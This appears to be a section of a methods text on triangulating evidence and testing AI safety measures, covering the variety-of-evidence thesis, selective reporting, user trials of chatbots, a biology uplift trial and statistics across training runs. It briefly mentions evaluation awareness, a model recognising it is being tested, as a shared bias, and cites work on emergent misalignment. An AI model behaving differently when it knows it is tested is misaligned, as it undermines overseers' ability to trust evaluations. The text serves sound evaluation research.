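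Shared assumptions can be hard to notice when the methods have different names. Three analyses of a drug trial might each predict the long-term benefit from a different blood test, yet all miss the same side effect. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, might affect every test of the model.

Adding comparison groups can produce more agreement without removing an error that the estimates share. Suppose harm falls by 2.5 points in Denmark after the notice arrives, by 0.5 in Norway and Sweden, and by 0.6 in Finland. Comparing Denmark with each of the other countries gives estimates of 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9. But if a Danish newspaper scandal caused 1.5 points of the Danish fall, the true effect is about 0.5 and all three estimates are too high by about 1.5. They also use the same Danish users, so an unlucky Danish sample would shift all three together.

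Biases from different sources can also mislead if they distort results in the same direction. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that triangulation may not increase confidence when the designs' biases all have the same direction and a similar size. In the Facebook research, participants' expectations in the trials and reverse causation in the surveys are unrelated, but both exaggerate harm.

### Whether varied evidence confirms more

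The idea behind triangulation is what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, which holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) built a model in which the thesis can fail, although some philosophers thought they could prove it formally. They used the model again in a 2003 book.

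An instrument, in their model, is any source of a positive or negative report. With probability $r$ it is reliable, and then its reports are always correct. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability $a$ whatever the truth is, and draws again each time. Suppose the hypothesis starts at 50%, and $r$ and $a$ are both 0.2. If the hypothesis is true, one instrument used twice gives two positive reports with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.232$. If the hypothesis is false, only a randomiser can do that, with probability $0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.032$. After two positives, the hypothesis has a probability of

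$$\frac{0.232}{0.232 + 0.032} = 0.88$$

With two separate instruments, each gives a positive with probability $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ if the hypothesis is true and $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ if it is false. The probability after two positives is

$$\frac{0.36^2}{0.36^2 + 0.16^2} = 0.84$$

The single instrument does better because its second report is also evidence about the instrument. A randomiser with $a = 0.2$ seldom gives two positives in a row, so two positives suggest that the instrument is reliable, and the probability of this rises from 0.2 to 0.76. Separate instruments give only one report each, and the probability that any given one is reliable rises only to 0.46. In this version of the model, the single instrument does better whenever a true hypothesis would produce a positive report less than half the time.

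The weak point is the assumption that unreliable sources are randomisers, because repeating a confounded study reproduces its error. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), François Claveau instead assumes that unreliable sources have a systematic bias, so each one gives either only positive reports or only negative ones. With the same numbers as before, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 69%. A second positive report from the same source leaves it there, while one from an independent source raises it to 84%.

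That preserves the thesis for sources that are either fully dependent or fully independent, but most real sources are somewhere in between. For example, two teams may use different equipment but rely on the same flawed background assumption. Claveau found that in such cases a little more independence can weaken the confirmation, though only when each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and few researchers would use a source that bad.

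*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, describes wider exceptions. It distinguishes evidence from sources whose reasons for being wrong are different from evidence about different consequences of the hypothesis. One of its examples can be recast as a medical case. Suppose a disease produces each of two antibodies in 33% of people who have it and in 1% of people who don't, and a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease. The laboratory is 75% likely to be reliable, and about 8% likely to report every test as positive. A positive test for one antibody raises the probability of disease to 79%. Testing again for the same antibody leaves that probability unchanged, but a positive test for the *other* antibody lowers it to 67%. Only about one in nine people with the disease has both antibodies, whereas a laboratory that always reports positives would report both, so the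 second result is mainly evidence that the laboratory is unreliable.

Using two independent laboratories doesn't necessarily prevent this. With somewhat different numbers, Claveau and Grenier get 85% from testing one consequence twice and 79% from testing two different consequences. They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

In Claveau and Grenier's model, fully independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more than fully dependent ones if nothing else changes. By numerical search, they also find cases where making the sources more independent lowers the probability of the hypothesis, even though the sources are probably reliable. These cases occur when the sources also test different consequences of the hypothesis. The problem seems limited when combining research designs, because a new design mainly changes the reasons why a study might be wrong. Using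 another outcome measure is closer to changing the consequence tested, which is a further reason for care with related measures.

*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2023) models both kinds of source more realistically. Reliable instruments make random errors, and biased instruments tend toward one report but don't always give it. The thesis still fails sometimes, but less often than in the earlier models, and it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

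The thesis can also fail in the earlier calculation, where the results were positive. There, a biased design gave a positive result 80% of the time, and two positives raised the claim's probability to 77% if they came from one design and 89% if they came from two. If a biased design gives a positive only 10% of the time, repeating one design is better, but only slightly, at 99.0% compared with 98.8% for two designs. With these inputs, repetition is better only if biased designs give positives less than about 13% of the time, and a bias that rarely produces a positive result isn't much of a threat.

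All these models take the degree of independence as given, but researchers have to work it out. They can do so by checking whether a particular rival explanation predicts the same result in the new study. Comparing the company's Danish users with Danish users of another chatbot removes the newspaper scandal as an explanation for the fall in harm, but users may still be too embarrassed to admit that they ignored the notice. So two studies can be independent with respect to one rival explanation and completely dependent with respect to another.

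### Choosing what to run and what to report

The calculations also assume that readers see every result. In the earlier example, three positives from three designs took a claim to 96%. Now suppose that a team runs six designs, gets three positives and three negatives, and publishes only the positives. Readers will still arrive at 96%. But each design gives a positive for 80% of true claims and 27.5% of false ones, so someone who saw all six results would arrive at

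$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2^3}{0.8^3 \times 0.2^3 + 0.275^3 \times 0.725^3} = 0.34$$

A team that runs six designs on a false claim has a 21% chance of getting at least three positive results. If it runs only three designs, the chance is 2.1%.

Selective reporting is easier when researchers combine designs than when they repeat the same study. Every design has real faults, so when a natural experiment gives an unwelcome answer, researchers can point to a weak instrument or an unusual cut-off and leave the result out in good conscience. A failed rerun of the same study is harder to dismiss, because whatever is wrong with it was also wrong with the original.

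*Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* describes a case in which agreement may have been misleading. The editors of a marketing journal discouraged exact reruns and promoted conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different procedures. Of 30 published results, 26 were very similar to the original, a surprisingly high rate for that field. The effects may have been robust, or the replicators may have used their freedom over procedures to get the expected answer. We can't tell which from the published results alone.

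Selection can also occur before there are results to report. García Meixide and Ríos Insua mention investigators who revise the eligibility rules, choose another control group or keep whichever version has the smallest standard error. Even a scrupulous team can bias every design with a single judgement. Suppose the company's analysts count the survey answer "not sure" as no harm. If the notice makes users less certain about what happened to them, this choice will make the notice look beneficial in the experiment, the natural experiment and the observational study.

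### Kunert's test

Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, examined whether agreement within a single paper is good evidence for an effect. He used the project described earlier, in which psychologists repeated 100 published findings. Some of the original papers had shown their effect more than once, usually with varied procedures. If those extra demonstrations were good evidence, independent teams should have reproduced these effects more often than effects shown only once.

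Independent teams were no more successful at reproducing effects that had an internal replication. They reproduced 12 of 42 such effects (29%), compared with 22 of 54 that had none (41%). In both groups, the effects shrank by an average of 0.20 on the scale of a correlation. Kunert calculated that these success rates were about nine times as likely if internal replication makes no difference as if it helps.

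He thinks questionable research practices are the best explanation. In surveys he cites, 42% to 50% of psychologists admitted that they had at least once reported only the studies that "worked". Stopping data collection as soon as a result becomes significant can raise the false positive rate from 5% to 22–29%. A researcher who uses these practices can produce several agreeing studies of an effect that doesn't exist.

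The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Kunert's 95% interval for the odds of success with an internal replication runs from about a quarter of the odds without one to about a third above them, so a modest benefit is still possible. Social psychology, whose findings are harder to reproduce, also accounted for 69% of the internally replicated effects and 46% of the others. Within social psychology, 5 of 29 effects with an internal replication were successfully reproduced, compared with 8 of 25 without. Within cognitive psychology, the numbers were 7 of 13 and 14 of 29, too small to support either view. Researchers may also have added studies because an effect looked doubtful, which would make internal replication seem less useful than it is.

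Kunert didn't test triangulation either. In most of the internal replications, researchers varied their own procedures, and he didn't compare randomised experiments with natural experiments or observational studies. The outcome was whether another team could reproduce the effect, and a confounded association can be reproduced every time. His study still gives good reason not to count several agreeing results from one team as if they came from several teams. Wolters draws a similar lesson for papers that report several designs at once.

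### Guarding against false agreement

Public registration helps prevent selective reporting if the team lists every design it will run and commits to reporting all of them. The plan should also state what would count as failure. According to Treur and colleagues, van de Weijer and colleagues specified in the study of education and wellbeing mentioned earlier that they would infer substantial confounding or reverse causation if the results were not significant and consistent. Some journals review the plan and accept the paper before anyone knows the results, so reporting a disagreement between designs doesn't put publication at risk.

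Registration is less convincing when the researchers have already worked with the data. In that case, they can split the data at random, using one part to choose the designs and the other to estimate the effect. This prevents them from choosing a design because of chance patterns in the data used for the estimate, but any confounding will be the same in both parts.

Wolters suggests involving more or less independent researchers in different parts of a project, so that one team's judgement doesn't influence all of it. The teams would have to agree on the target effect first, or they may answer different questions. Ideally, no team would see the others' results before finishing its own analysis.

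Separate teams can still interpret their results using the same theory. Wolters gives an example from Alzheimer's disease, in which patients have low levels of the protein fragment amyloid-β42 in the fluid around the brain. Researchers have traditionally taken this as a sign that the fragment is accumulating harmfully in the brain. A recent alternative is that patients have too little working amyloid-β42, which would suggest a different treatment. The question is unsettled, but many teams could measure the same low levels and agree on the wrong interpretation.

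To address shared assumptions, García Meixide and Ríos Insua recommend writing down what each analysis depends on. A short record for the Facebook research might look like this.

| Assumption | Trials | College study | Surveys of adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part in a study of Facebook doesn't change people's answers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Without Facebook, mental health would have changed equally at early and late colleges | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
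| After adjustment, heavy and light users differ only in their use | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Technology doesn't change how people describe the same mood | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Each of the first three assumptions affects only one column, so agreement among the studies is some evidence that they hold. The last assumption affects every column, and another questionnaire study wouldn't test it. Hospital admissions for self-harm would depend on it less, though they cover only the most severe cases. A list like this contains only assumptions somebody thought of, which is another reason to ask an outsider to help write it.

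### When the designs disagree

A disagreement too large to be chance doesn't show which study, if any, is wrong, and siding with the majority can give the wrong answer. Suppose that in a randomised drug trial, 20% of treated patients and 25% of controls die. Researchers also compare the treated patients with untreated patients in three hospital registries, where 30%, 31% and 30% died. All three registry comparisons show a benefit of 10 or 11 percentage points, against 5 in the trial. But if the registries all date from years when general care was worse, these comparisons all overstate the benefit for the same reason, and adjusting for the patients' characteristics won't correct that. García Meixide and Ríos Insua would judge the other comparisons against a credible randomised one, since pooling them as equals ignores what is known about their quality.

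Without an anchor, bias and a real difference between settings can look the same. Wolters considers telling them apart arguably the biggest challenge in triangulation once random error has been ruled out. He suggests applying several methods to the same dataset. If an experiment in Denmark found that the notice reduced harm by 2 points and an observational study in the United States found a 3.6-point reduction, the company could run an observational study in Denmark too. If that gave 3.5 points, the method would probably explain most of the gap, because both Danish studies cover the same population.

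If the Danish observational study gives 2.1 points, the country matters, for either of two reasons. The notice may work better for Americans, or the Americans who choose it may be unusually cautious. The breastfeeding studies in Britain and Brazil showed how much confounding can vary between places. An American experiment would distinguish between the two explanations.

Two sound instruments can also disagree within one population, because each gives the effect only for the people whose choice it changes. Suppose the notice lowers harm by 1 point among cautious users and 3 points among the rest, and each group makes up half of all users, so the average effect is 2. An email persuades 20% of cautious users and 10% of the others to switch the notice on. A pop-up message persuades 5% and 25%. Using each as an instrument gives

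$$\frac{0.20 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 3}{0.20 + 0.10} = 1.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.05 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 3}{0.05 + 0.25} = 2.7$$

If the company has measured caution, it can estimate the effect separately in each group and weight the groups equally. Both instruments will then give an estimate of 2. Any remaining gap between the estimates points to bias or to some other difference between the two sets of people.

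Differences between samples can also mislead. Gutierrez and colleagues note that alcohol might affect dementia differently in people with high blood pressure, but that bias can create the same appearance. Alcohol can raise blood pressure, so people with high blood pressure who don't drink are more likely than those who drink to have another cause, such as kidney disease. If that cause also raises the risk of dementia, drinkers in this group will look relatively healthy even if alcohol has the same effect on everyone.

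Sometimes results disagree because the outcome was measured differently. Treur and colleagues describe research on whether drinking in pregnancy leads to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in the child. The pattern of association depended on whether mothers or teachers reported the symptoms, and on which questionnaire they used. Mothers and teachers may judge the same behaviour differently, or children may behave differently at home and at school. Having trained observers watch the same children in both places would help to show which explanation is right.

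Researchers who claim that two settings really differ should make a prediction they can check with another comparison. If the notice works better in the United States because many Americans live far from a pharmacy, it should also work better for Danes who live far from one. Random assignment within Denmark would let the company test this without comparing the two countries.

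## Testing AI safety measures aimed at users

The chatbot notice in the earlier examples is imaginary, but AI companies do use warnings, age limits and restrictions on access. Whether these measures work depends on what happens to people, which can't be determined from the model's answers alone. Few studies have tested such a measure directly. Most examine the harm a measure is meant to prevent, which is still useful because a break reminder won't make anyone less lonely if long sessions don't cause loneliness.

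### Time spent with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 people who completed it had agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or whatever they liked). Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

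At equal daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. The regression coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one. If these are points on the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 4, the larger difference is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Adjusting for daily use weakens this comparison. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the type of chatbot changed how long they used it. Six minutes a day is ordinary with the engaging voice, but someone who chats by text for that long is keener than most text users. Comparing people with equal use therefore partly undoes random assignment. If keen users tend to become lonelier for other reasons, the adjustment makes the voices look better than they are. It also removes any harm the voices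 do by keeping people online longer. A company deciding whether to offer a voice would want the unadjusted difference between the groups.

The trial's results on time spent with the chatbot are more relevant to a break reminder. Participants who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even allowing for their scores at the start. But the researchers did not randomise time spent, so this part of the trial is a controlled observational study. As in the studies that followed adolescents' social media use, an upsetting event during the study could have caused both the loneliness and the extra use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain that.

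Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, paired the trial with data from the ChatGPT platform. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues, such as pet names or requests for support, and surveyed 4,076 users. The heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode showed these cues more often than a random sample of voice users, in some cases more than twice as often. Even among heavy users, most people rarely showed any given cue, but a small number did so in over half their conversations. A few users showed more cues over the weeks, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in those users' lives had caused the increase.

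The researchers call the trial and the platform data highly complementary, and in both, heavy use is associated with signs of emotional dependence. But the trial did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot, so both findings about time are observational. One bias could explain both, since lonely or troubled people may talk to chatbots more. The platform data do show that the pattern isn't limited to paid volunteers. To find out whether the time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomise something that changes it, such as a break reminder.

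Dropout is another worry. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined the trial, and fewer than two in five finished. The nine conditions ended with similar numbers of people, 109 on average and never fewer than 99, which is mildly reassuring. But the people who dropped out of the text conditions could still have differed from those who dropped out of the voice conditions.

### Access to AI in a biology laboratory

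Some access restrictions are meant to stop novices from learning dangerous laboratory skills from an AI model. They can help only if the model makes novices more capable than a search engine would, a gain researchers call human uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for this uplift with 153 people with little laboratory experience.

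Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore compares access without these classifiers to a nearly complete ban, and the difference in success between the groups is roughly the largest reduction that restricting these models could achieve among similar people.

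Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and a larger share of the group completed 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

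Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a non-significant difference, such as the trial's main result, is not by itself evidence of safety. They want researchers to decide beforehand how large an increase would be worrying (their example is fivefold) and to claim safety only if the data rule it out. By that standard the result for the core tasks is reassuring, because the interval's upper limit is 2.62, but the trial can't exclude a doubling. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Whether a doubling matters depends on the harm, and it plausibly would for making a virus.

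The intermediate steps are related measures of the same skill. They can detect smaller effects than the final outcome can, but someone who gets further and still fails has not made a virus. They are also not 21 separate findings, because the same people took the steps in sequence. The models of mid-2025 probably helped these novices a little.

Participants' own opinions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while people with AI grew less confident that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

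### Warnings during ordinary use

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that warns people about problems in chatbot answers. The extension sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second model, which checks for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. If the model finds one, the extension puts a small flag under the answer. The study followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. The extension recorded its flags without showing them in the first week, then showed them in the second.

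Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Their average rating of how often chatbots are correct fell significantly, from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale. But they also reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often, with the average falling from 3.64 to 2.93. If these results are taken at face value, the flags made people more sceptical and less inclined to look further.

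The study can't show that the flags caused either change, because every participant went from hidden to visible flags at the same point, and anything else that differed between the two weeks could be responsible. The first survey asked how often chatbots had been correct over the past month, while the second asked only about the period with visible flags. Participants also talked about different things. The number of conversations about physical health rose from 21 to 41, and the second model flagged 69% of answers in such conversations across the two weeks. Participants had just answered a survey about AI risks and could earn up to $40 for rating the flags, so they probably read them more carefully than ordinary users would. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that the differences can't be attributed solely to the tool.

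The logs are somewhat better evidence, because the hidden flags show how people respond to a suspect answer without a warning. Users asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of flagged answers in the first week and 10.8% in the second. The increase was not statistically significant when Elangovan and colleagues compared each participant's two weeks.

The extension can already hide its flags, so keeping them hidden from a random half of the participants in the second week would have been a simple way to make this a randomised experiment. The study would have needed more people, though. Reliably detecting a difference between 8.7% and 10.8% requires about 3,100 flagged answers in each group. At 24 per person, that is about 130 people per group, and in practice more, because one person's responses tend to be alike.

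Such a trial should also look at the answers without flags. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and others described the tool as a safety net. But the second model's judgments about whether a conversation contained any problem matched the researchers' own labels only 75% of the time. A warning system could make people more likely to act on the errors it misses.

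### Sudden changes to a service

Companies and regulators sometimes change a chatbot for millions of people overnight. These changes look like ideal natural experiments, but very few studies have examined how they affected users.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the protest by users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. OpenAI temporarily restored the model for paying users, then ended access for software developers in February 2026. According to the paper, no published study had tested the claims made in this dispute. The paper assesses the models, so the effect of the withdrawal on users' well-being still seems to be unstudied.

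The effect of withdrawing GPT-4o would now be hard to study, because the switch left few unaffected ChatGPT users to serve as a comparison. Restoring GPT-4o for paying users created two groups, but those who pay are probably more attached to the chatbot, and OpenAI restored it because people had complained. Posts by angry users show how strongly some people felt, but not how the rest fared. The best hope is a survey that was already asking people about their mood and chatbot use that summer.

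There is slightly more evidence about the effects of GPT-4o's release. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional engagement on a large ChatGPT forum began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release. The model may have caused the rise, but the study had no comparison group, so publicity around the launch or a change in who joined the forum would explain it equally well.

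Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025. No estimate of the effect on teenagers appears to have been published yet. Researchers could use regression discontinuity at 18, as with Australia's age limit for social media. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people can easily sign up with a false age. The comparison would therefore understate the effect on those who lost access, and it wouldn't measure anything about the evaders, who are probably the most attached. Researchers would also need to ask about age in an independent survey, because the company's records contain the false ages.

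Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 offers a better comparison group, because neighbouring countries kept the service. Comparing them could help show what happens when people lose a chatbot altogether. But the ban lasted only about a month, and few people had relied on a chatbot for long by then, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of an age limit or a reminder today.

A company could test a safety measure the way *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) tested an AI tool on Change.org. The platform gave the tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. The researchers registered a difference-in-differences analysis in advance. They counted access to the tool, rather than use of it, as the intervention, so people's choice to use it could not bias the result.

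A study labeled a quasi-experiment may still lack this protection. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares the Reddit posts of AI companion users with those of three other groups, before and after the users started. No outside event determined who used a companion, so whatever led people to start could also have changed how they posted. The results also depended on the comparison group. Companion users' posting frequency rose by about 50% relative to one group but did not change significantly relative to another.

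### Why trials of AI are difficult

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants. Several of the difficulties the interviewees described hardly arise in drug trials.

The model can change during the study. One cybersecurity expert noticed the same model refusing more requests than it had when the expert's team began planning. If an update reaches both groups at once, the comparison between them stays fair, although it covers a mixture of versions. If participants have different versions at the same time, the groups may no longer be comparable. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pinning the version, which means keeping it fixed throughout. Pinning makes sense for measuring what one model can do, but for a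 warning that will stay in place through many updates, an average over several versions may be closer to the target effect. Updates are a greater danger to before-and-after studies and staggered rollouts, because an update can coincide with the introduction of the measure being tested.

People in the control group may also get the treatment. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI. The problem is much larger outside a laboratory. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, the apparent gain shrinks by about a quarter, just as it did when a quarter of users couldn't see the chatbot notice. The experts' suggestions include monitoring participants and offering an amnesty at the end, when they can admit to using AI without losing their pay.

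When a study tests an age limit or access restriction, users switching to another chatbot may be part of the effect it should measure rather than a source of bias. If most teenagers who lose one service go to a similar one, the limit achieves little. It might achieve much more if every company adopted it, but that is a different target effect, and a study of one company can't estimate it.

A third difficulty is that people get better at using AI. One expert expected a complete novice to gain little, but thought that the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that people often want to know what users will be able to do a few years after a model's release, while a trial measures what they can do now. The reassuring part of Hong and colleagues' result therefore goes out of date as both the models and their users improve. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using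 past trials to estimate how uplift rises with a model's benchmark scores, then predicting uplift for new models and running new trials only to check the predictions. Such predictions would be very uncertain because there are so few trials to learn from. Hong and colleagues' participants also did much worse than the models' benchmark scores might have suggested.

Researchers disagree about how strong the statistical evidence should be. Under the 2026 guidelines, a new causal claim should have a p-value below 0.005. Vaccaro and colleagues want lenient corrections for multiple tests and samples large enough to detect a worrying effect 95% of the time, because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. Each position seems reasonable for a different kind of claim. If the claim is that AI helps people do harm, missing a real effect is the worse mistake. If the claim is that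 a warning protects users, the stricter threshold makes more sense, because a false positive leaves them relying on something useless. The engaging voice's apparent benefit for loneliness, with a p-value of 0.02, would not meet that threshold.

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the company plans the study before it releases the measure. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts noted that companies often release products in stages anyway, so coordinating with researchers would add little burden. According to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, an organisation can randomise who gets access to an intervention, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. It can also stagger the rollout to allow a difference-in-differences analysis.

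### A hypothetical plan for a break reminder

This plan and its results are invented. The chatbot company wants to show a message suggesting a break after 30 minutes of continuous use. The target effect is how much the message reduces problematic use over four weeks among people who use the chatbot for more than an hour a day. The restriction to heavy users is important because even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged only 28 minutes a day, so few participants would ever have seen such a message.

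The company chooses three related measures and expects all of them to fall if the reminder works. The first is a questionnaire on problematic use, though people may answer with what they wish were true. The second is the time a person's phone records on any chatbot between midnight and 5 a.m., but this leaves out daytime use and laptops. The third is a rating of the person's chatbot use by someone who lives with them, who sees only part of that use. Total time would be a worse measure because a long session may be useful work.

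In a four-week trial, half the volunteers, chosen at random, get the reminder, and the others get a message of the same length about an unrelated feature. The trial uses all three measures. Phang and colleagues believe that users should knowingly agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so these volunteers will know roughly what the study is about. Those who see the reminder may say what they think the company hopes to hear, which would exaggerate the benefit on the questionnaire but hardly affect the phone records. Heavy users who find the reminder annoying may also drop out, which would make the reminder look more effective than it is, so the company asks everyone at the start for permission to keep collecting phone records if they leave.

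To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations, the trial needs about 1,570 people in each group. That isn't enough to interpret a disappointing result. An estimate of 0.01 would have an interval of about −0.06 to 0.08, which wouldn't rule out a worthwhile benefit. With 5,000 in each group, the interval would be −0.03 to 0.05. If only 39% of volunteers finish, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the company has to recruit about 26,000 people to end with 5,000 in each group.

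The next study is a staggered rollout, in which the reminder reaches one country after another over three months, in the order translators finish it. In every country, a panel of heavy users shares phone records and answers a monthly survey on many subjects, including problematic use. Few of them will connect the survey with the reminder, so their expectations should affect their answers less than in the trial. The main risk is that a new model or a rival's launch changes people's habits in the early countries, which could bias the result in either direction. Using several start dates reduces this risk, because a single event is unlikely to coincide with the reminder's arrival in each country.

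Users can switch the reminder off, so analysts use the company's logs to compare late-night use among those who do and those who don't, adjusting for age and for use before the reminder arrived. The people most attached to the chatbot are probably the most likely to switch it off, so the comparison should exaggerate the reminder's benefit. The logs also cover only the company's own chatbot, so if someone moves to a rival at midnight, the reminder will appear to have worked.

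The table gives three possible sets of results, as improvements in standard deviations. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02.

| Design and measure | Everything improves | Only the answers improve | Only volunteers improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Trial, late-night time by phone | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, questionnaire | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
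| Rollout, late-night time by phone | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logs, late-night time on own chatbot | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

If all the results show improvement, the reminder very probably works, with an effect of a little under 0.1. Volunteers' expectations can't easily explain the phone records, and the difference between randomly assigned groups can't be due to a rival's launch. The logs give a larger figure, as the company predicted, but add little to the case.

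If only the questionnaire answers improve, agreement between the trial and the rollout is weak evidence of a benefit, because both use the same questionnaire and the reminder may have taught people what a sensible user would say. If housemates also notice an improvement, the reminder may be reducing compulsive use during the day, which the late-night measure misses. If they notice nothing, the company has no good evidence of a benefit. The logs still show less late-night use, either because users who kept the reminder on differed from those who turned it off or because users moved to other chatbots. The company can check the second explanation in the trial by seeing whether time on its own chatbot fell while total chatbot time did not.

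If only volunteers improve, the results of both designs may be correct. People who join a study about chatbot use may already want to cut down, and a reminder may help them more than it helps everyone else. Or users may stop noticing the reminder after a month. To check this, the company should look at the first four weeks after the reminder was introduced in each country. A benefit that appears and then fades suggests that users stopped noticing it. If there is no benefit even at the start, the company can return to the trial and compare volunteers who said beforehand that they wanted to cut down with those who didn't. If only the first group improved, offering the reminder as an option makes more sense than showing it to everyone.

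## Testing safety changes made to AI models

A company can also try to reduce harm by changing the model itself. It can alter the training data, add safety training that rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others, or filter the output to block certain answers. The outcome is then the model's behaviour, which is much easier to observe than a user's mood or health. A developer can ask a model a thousand questions in minutes, and no data are lost to participants dropping out. But researchers with this much data can easily overestimate how much evidence they have.

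### What counts as one trial

Suppose the chatbot company retrains its model on new examples so that it withholds any drug dose it is unsure of. To test this change in a randomised experiment, the company trains several models with the new examples and several without them, and keeps the rest of the training setup the same. Each training run gets its own random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order of the training examples, so runs with the same setup still produce somewhat different models. The runs are interchangeable until the company draws the seeds, so it can randomly assign the new examples to half of them, and factors such as a cautious user's preference cannot confound the comparison.

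The seed alone can matter a good deal. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave two small open models further training on two harmless sets of general instructions. They did this five times for each combination, changing only the seed, and then put 440 unsafe requests to every resulting model. In the most variable case, the share of requests that the model fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. An analyst who had only those two models, and who treated the 440 answers from each as independent trials, would get a standard error of 0.028 for the difference and a p-value of about 0.001. Yet both models came from the same recipe. (They are the extremes of five runs, and some of the gap comes from randomness in generating the answers, so a typical pair would differ by less.)

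Suppose the company trains $S$ models in the same way and asks each one $N$ different questions. The standard error of the estimated rate of wrong doses is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{S \times N}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the spread between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is the spread between single answers. If 20% of answers give a wrong dose, $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is 40 percentage points. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be 3 points.

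| Models trained | Questions to each | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 |

A thousand questions put to one trained model amount to one trial of the training. Statisticians call the mistake of counting them as a thousand trials pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the same mistake in network simulations, where a million data packets from one run are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates that counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size of one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

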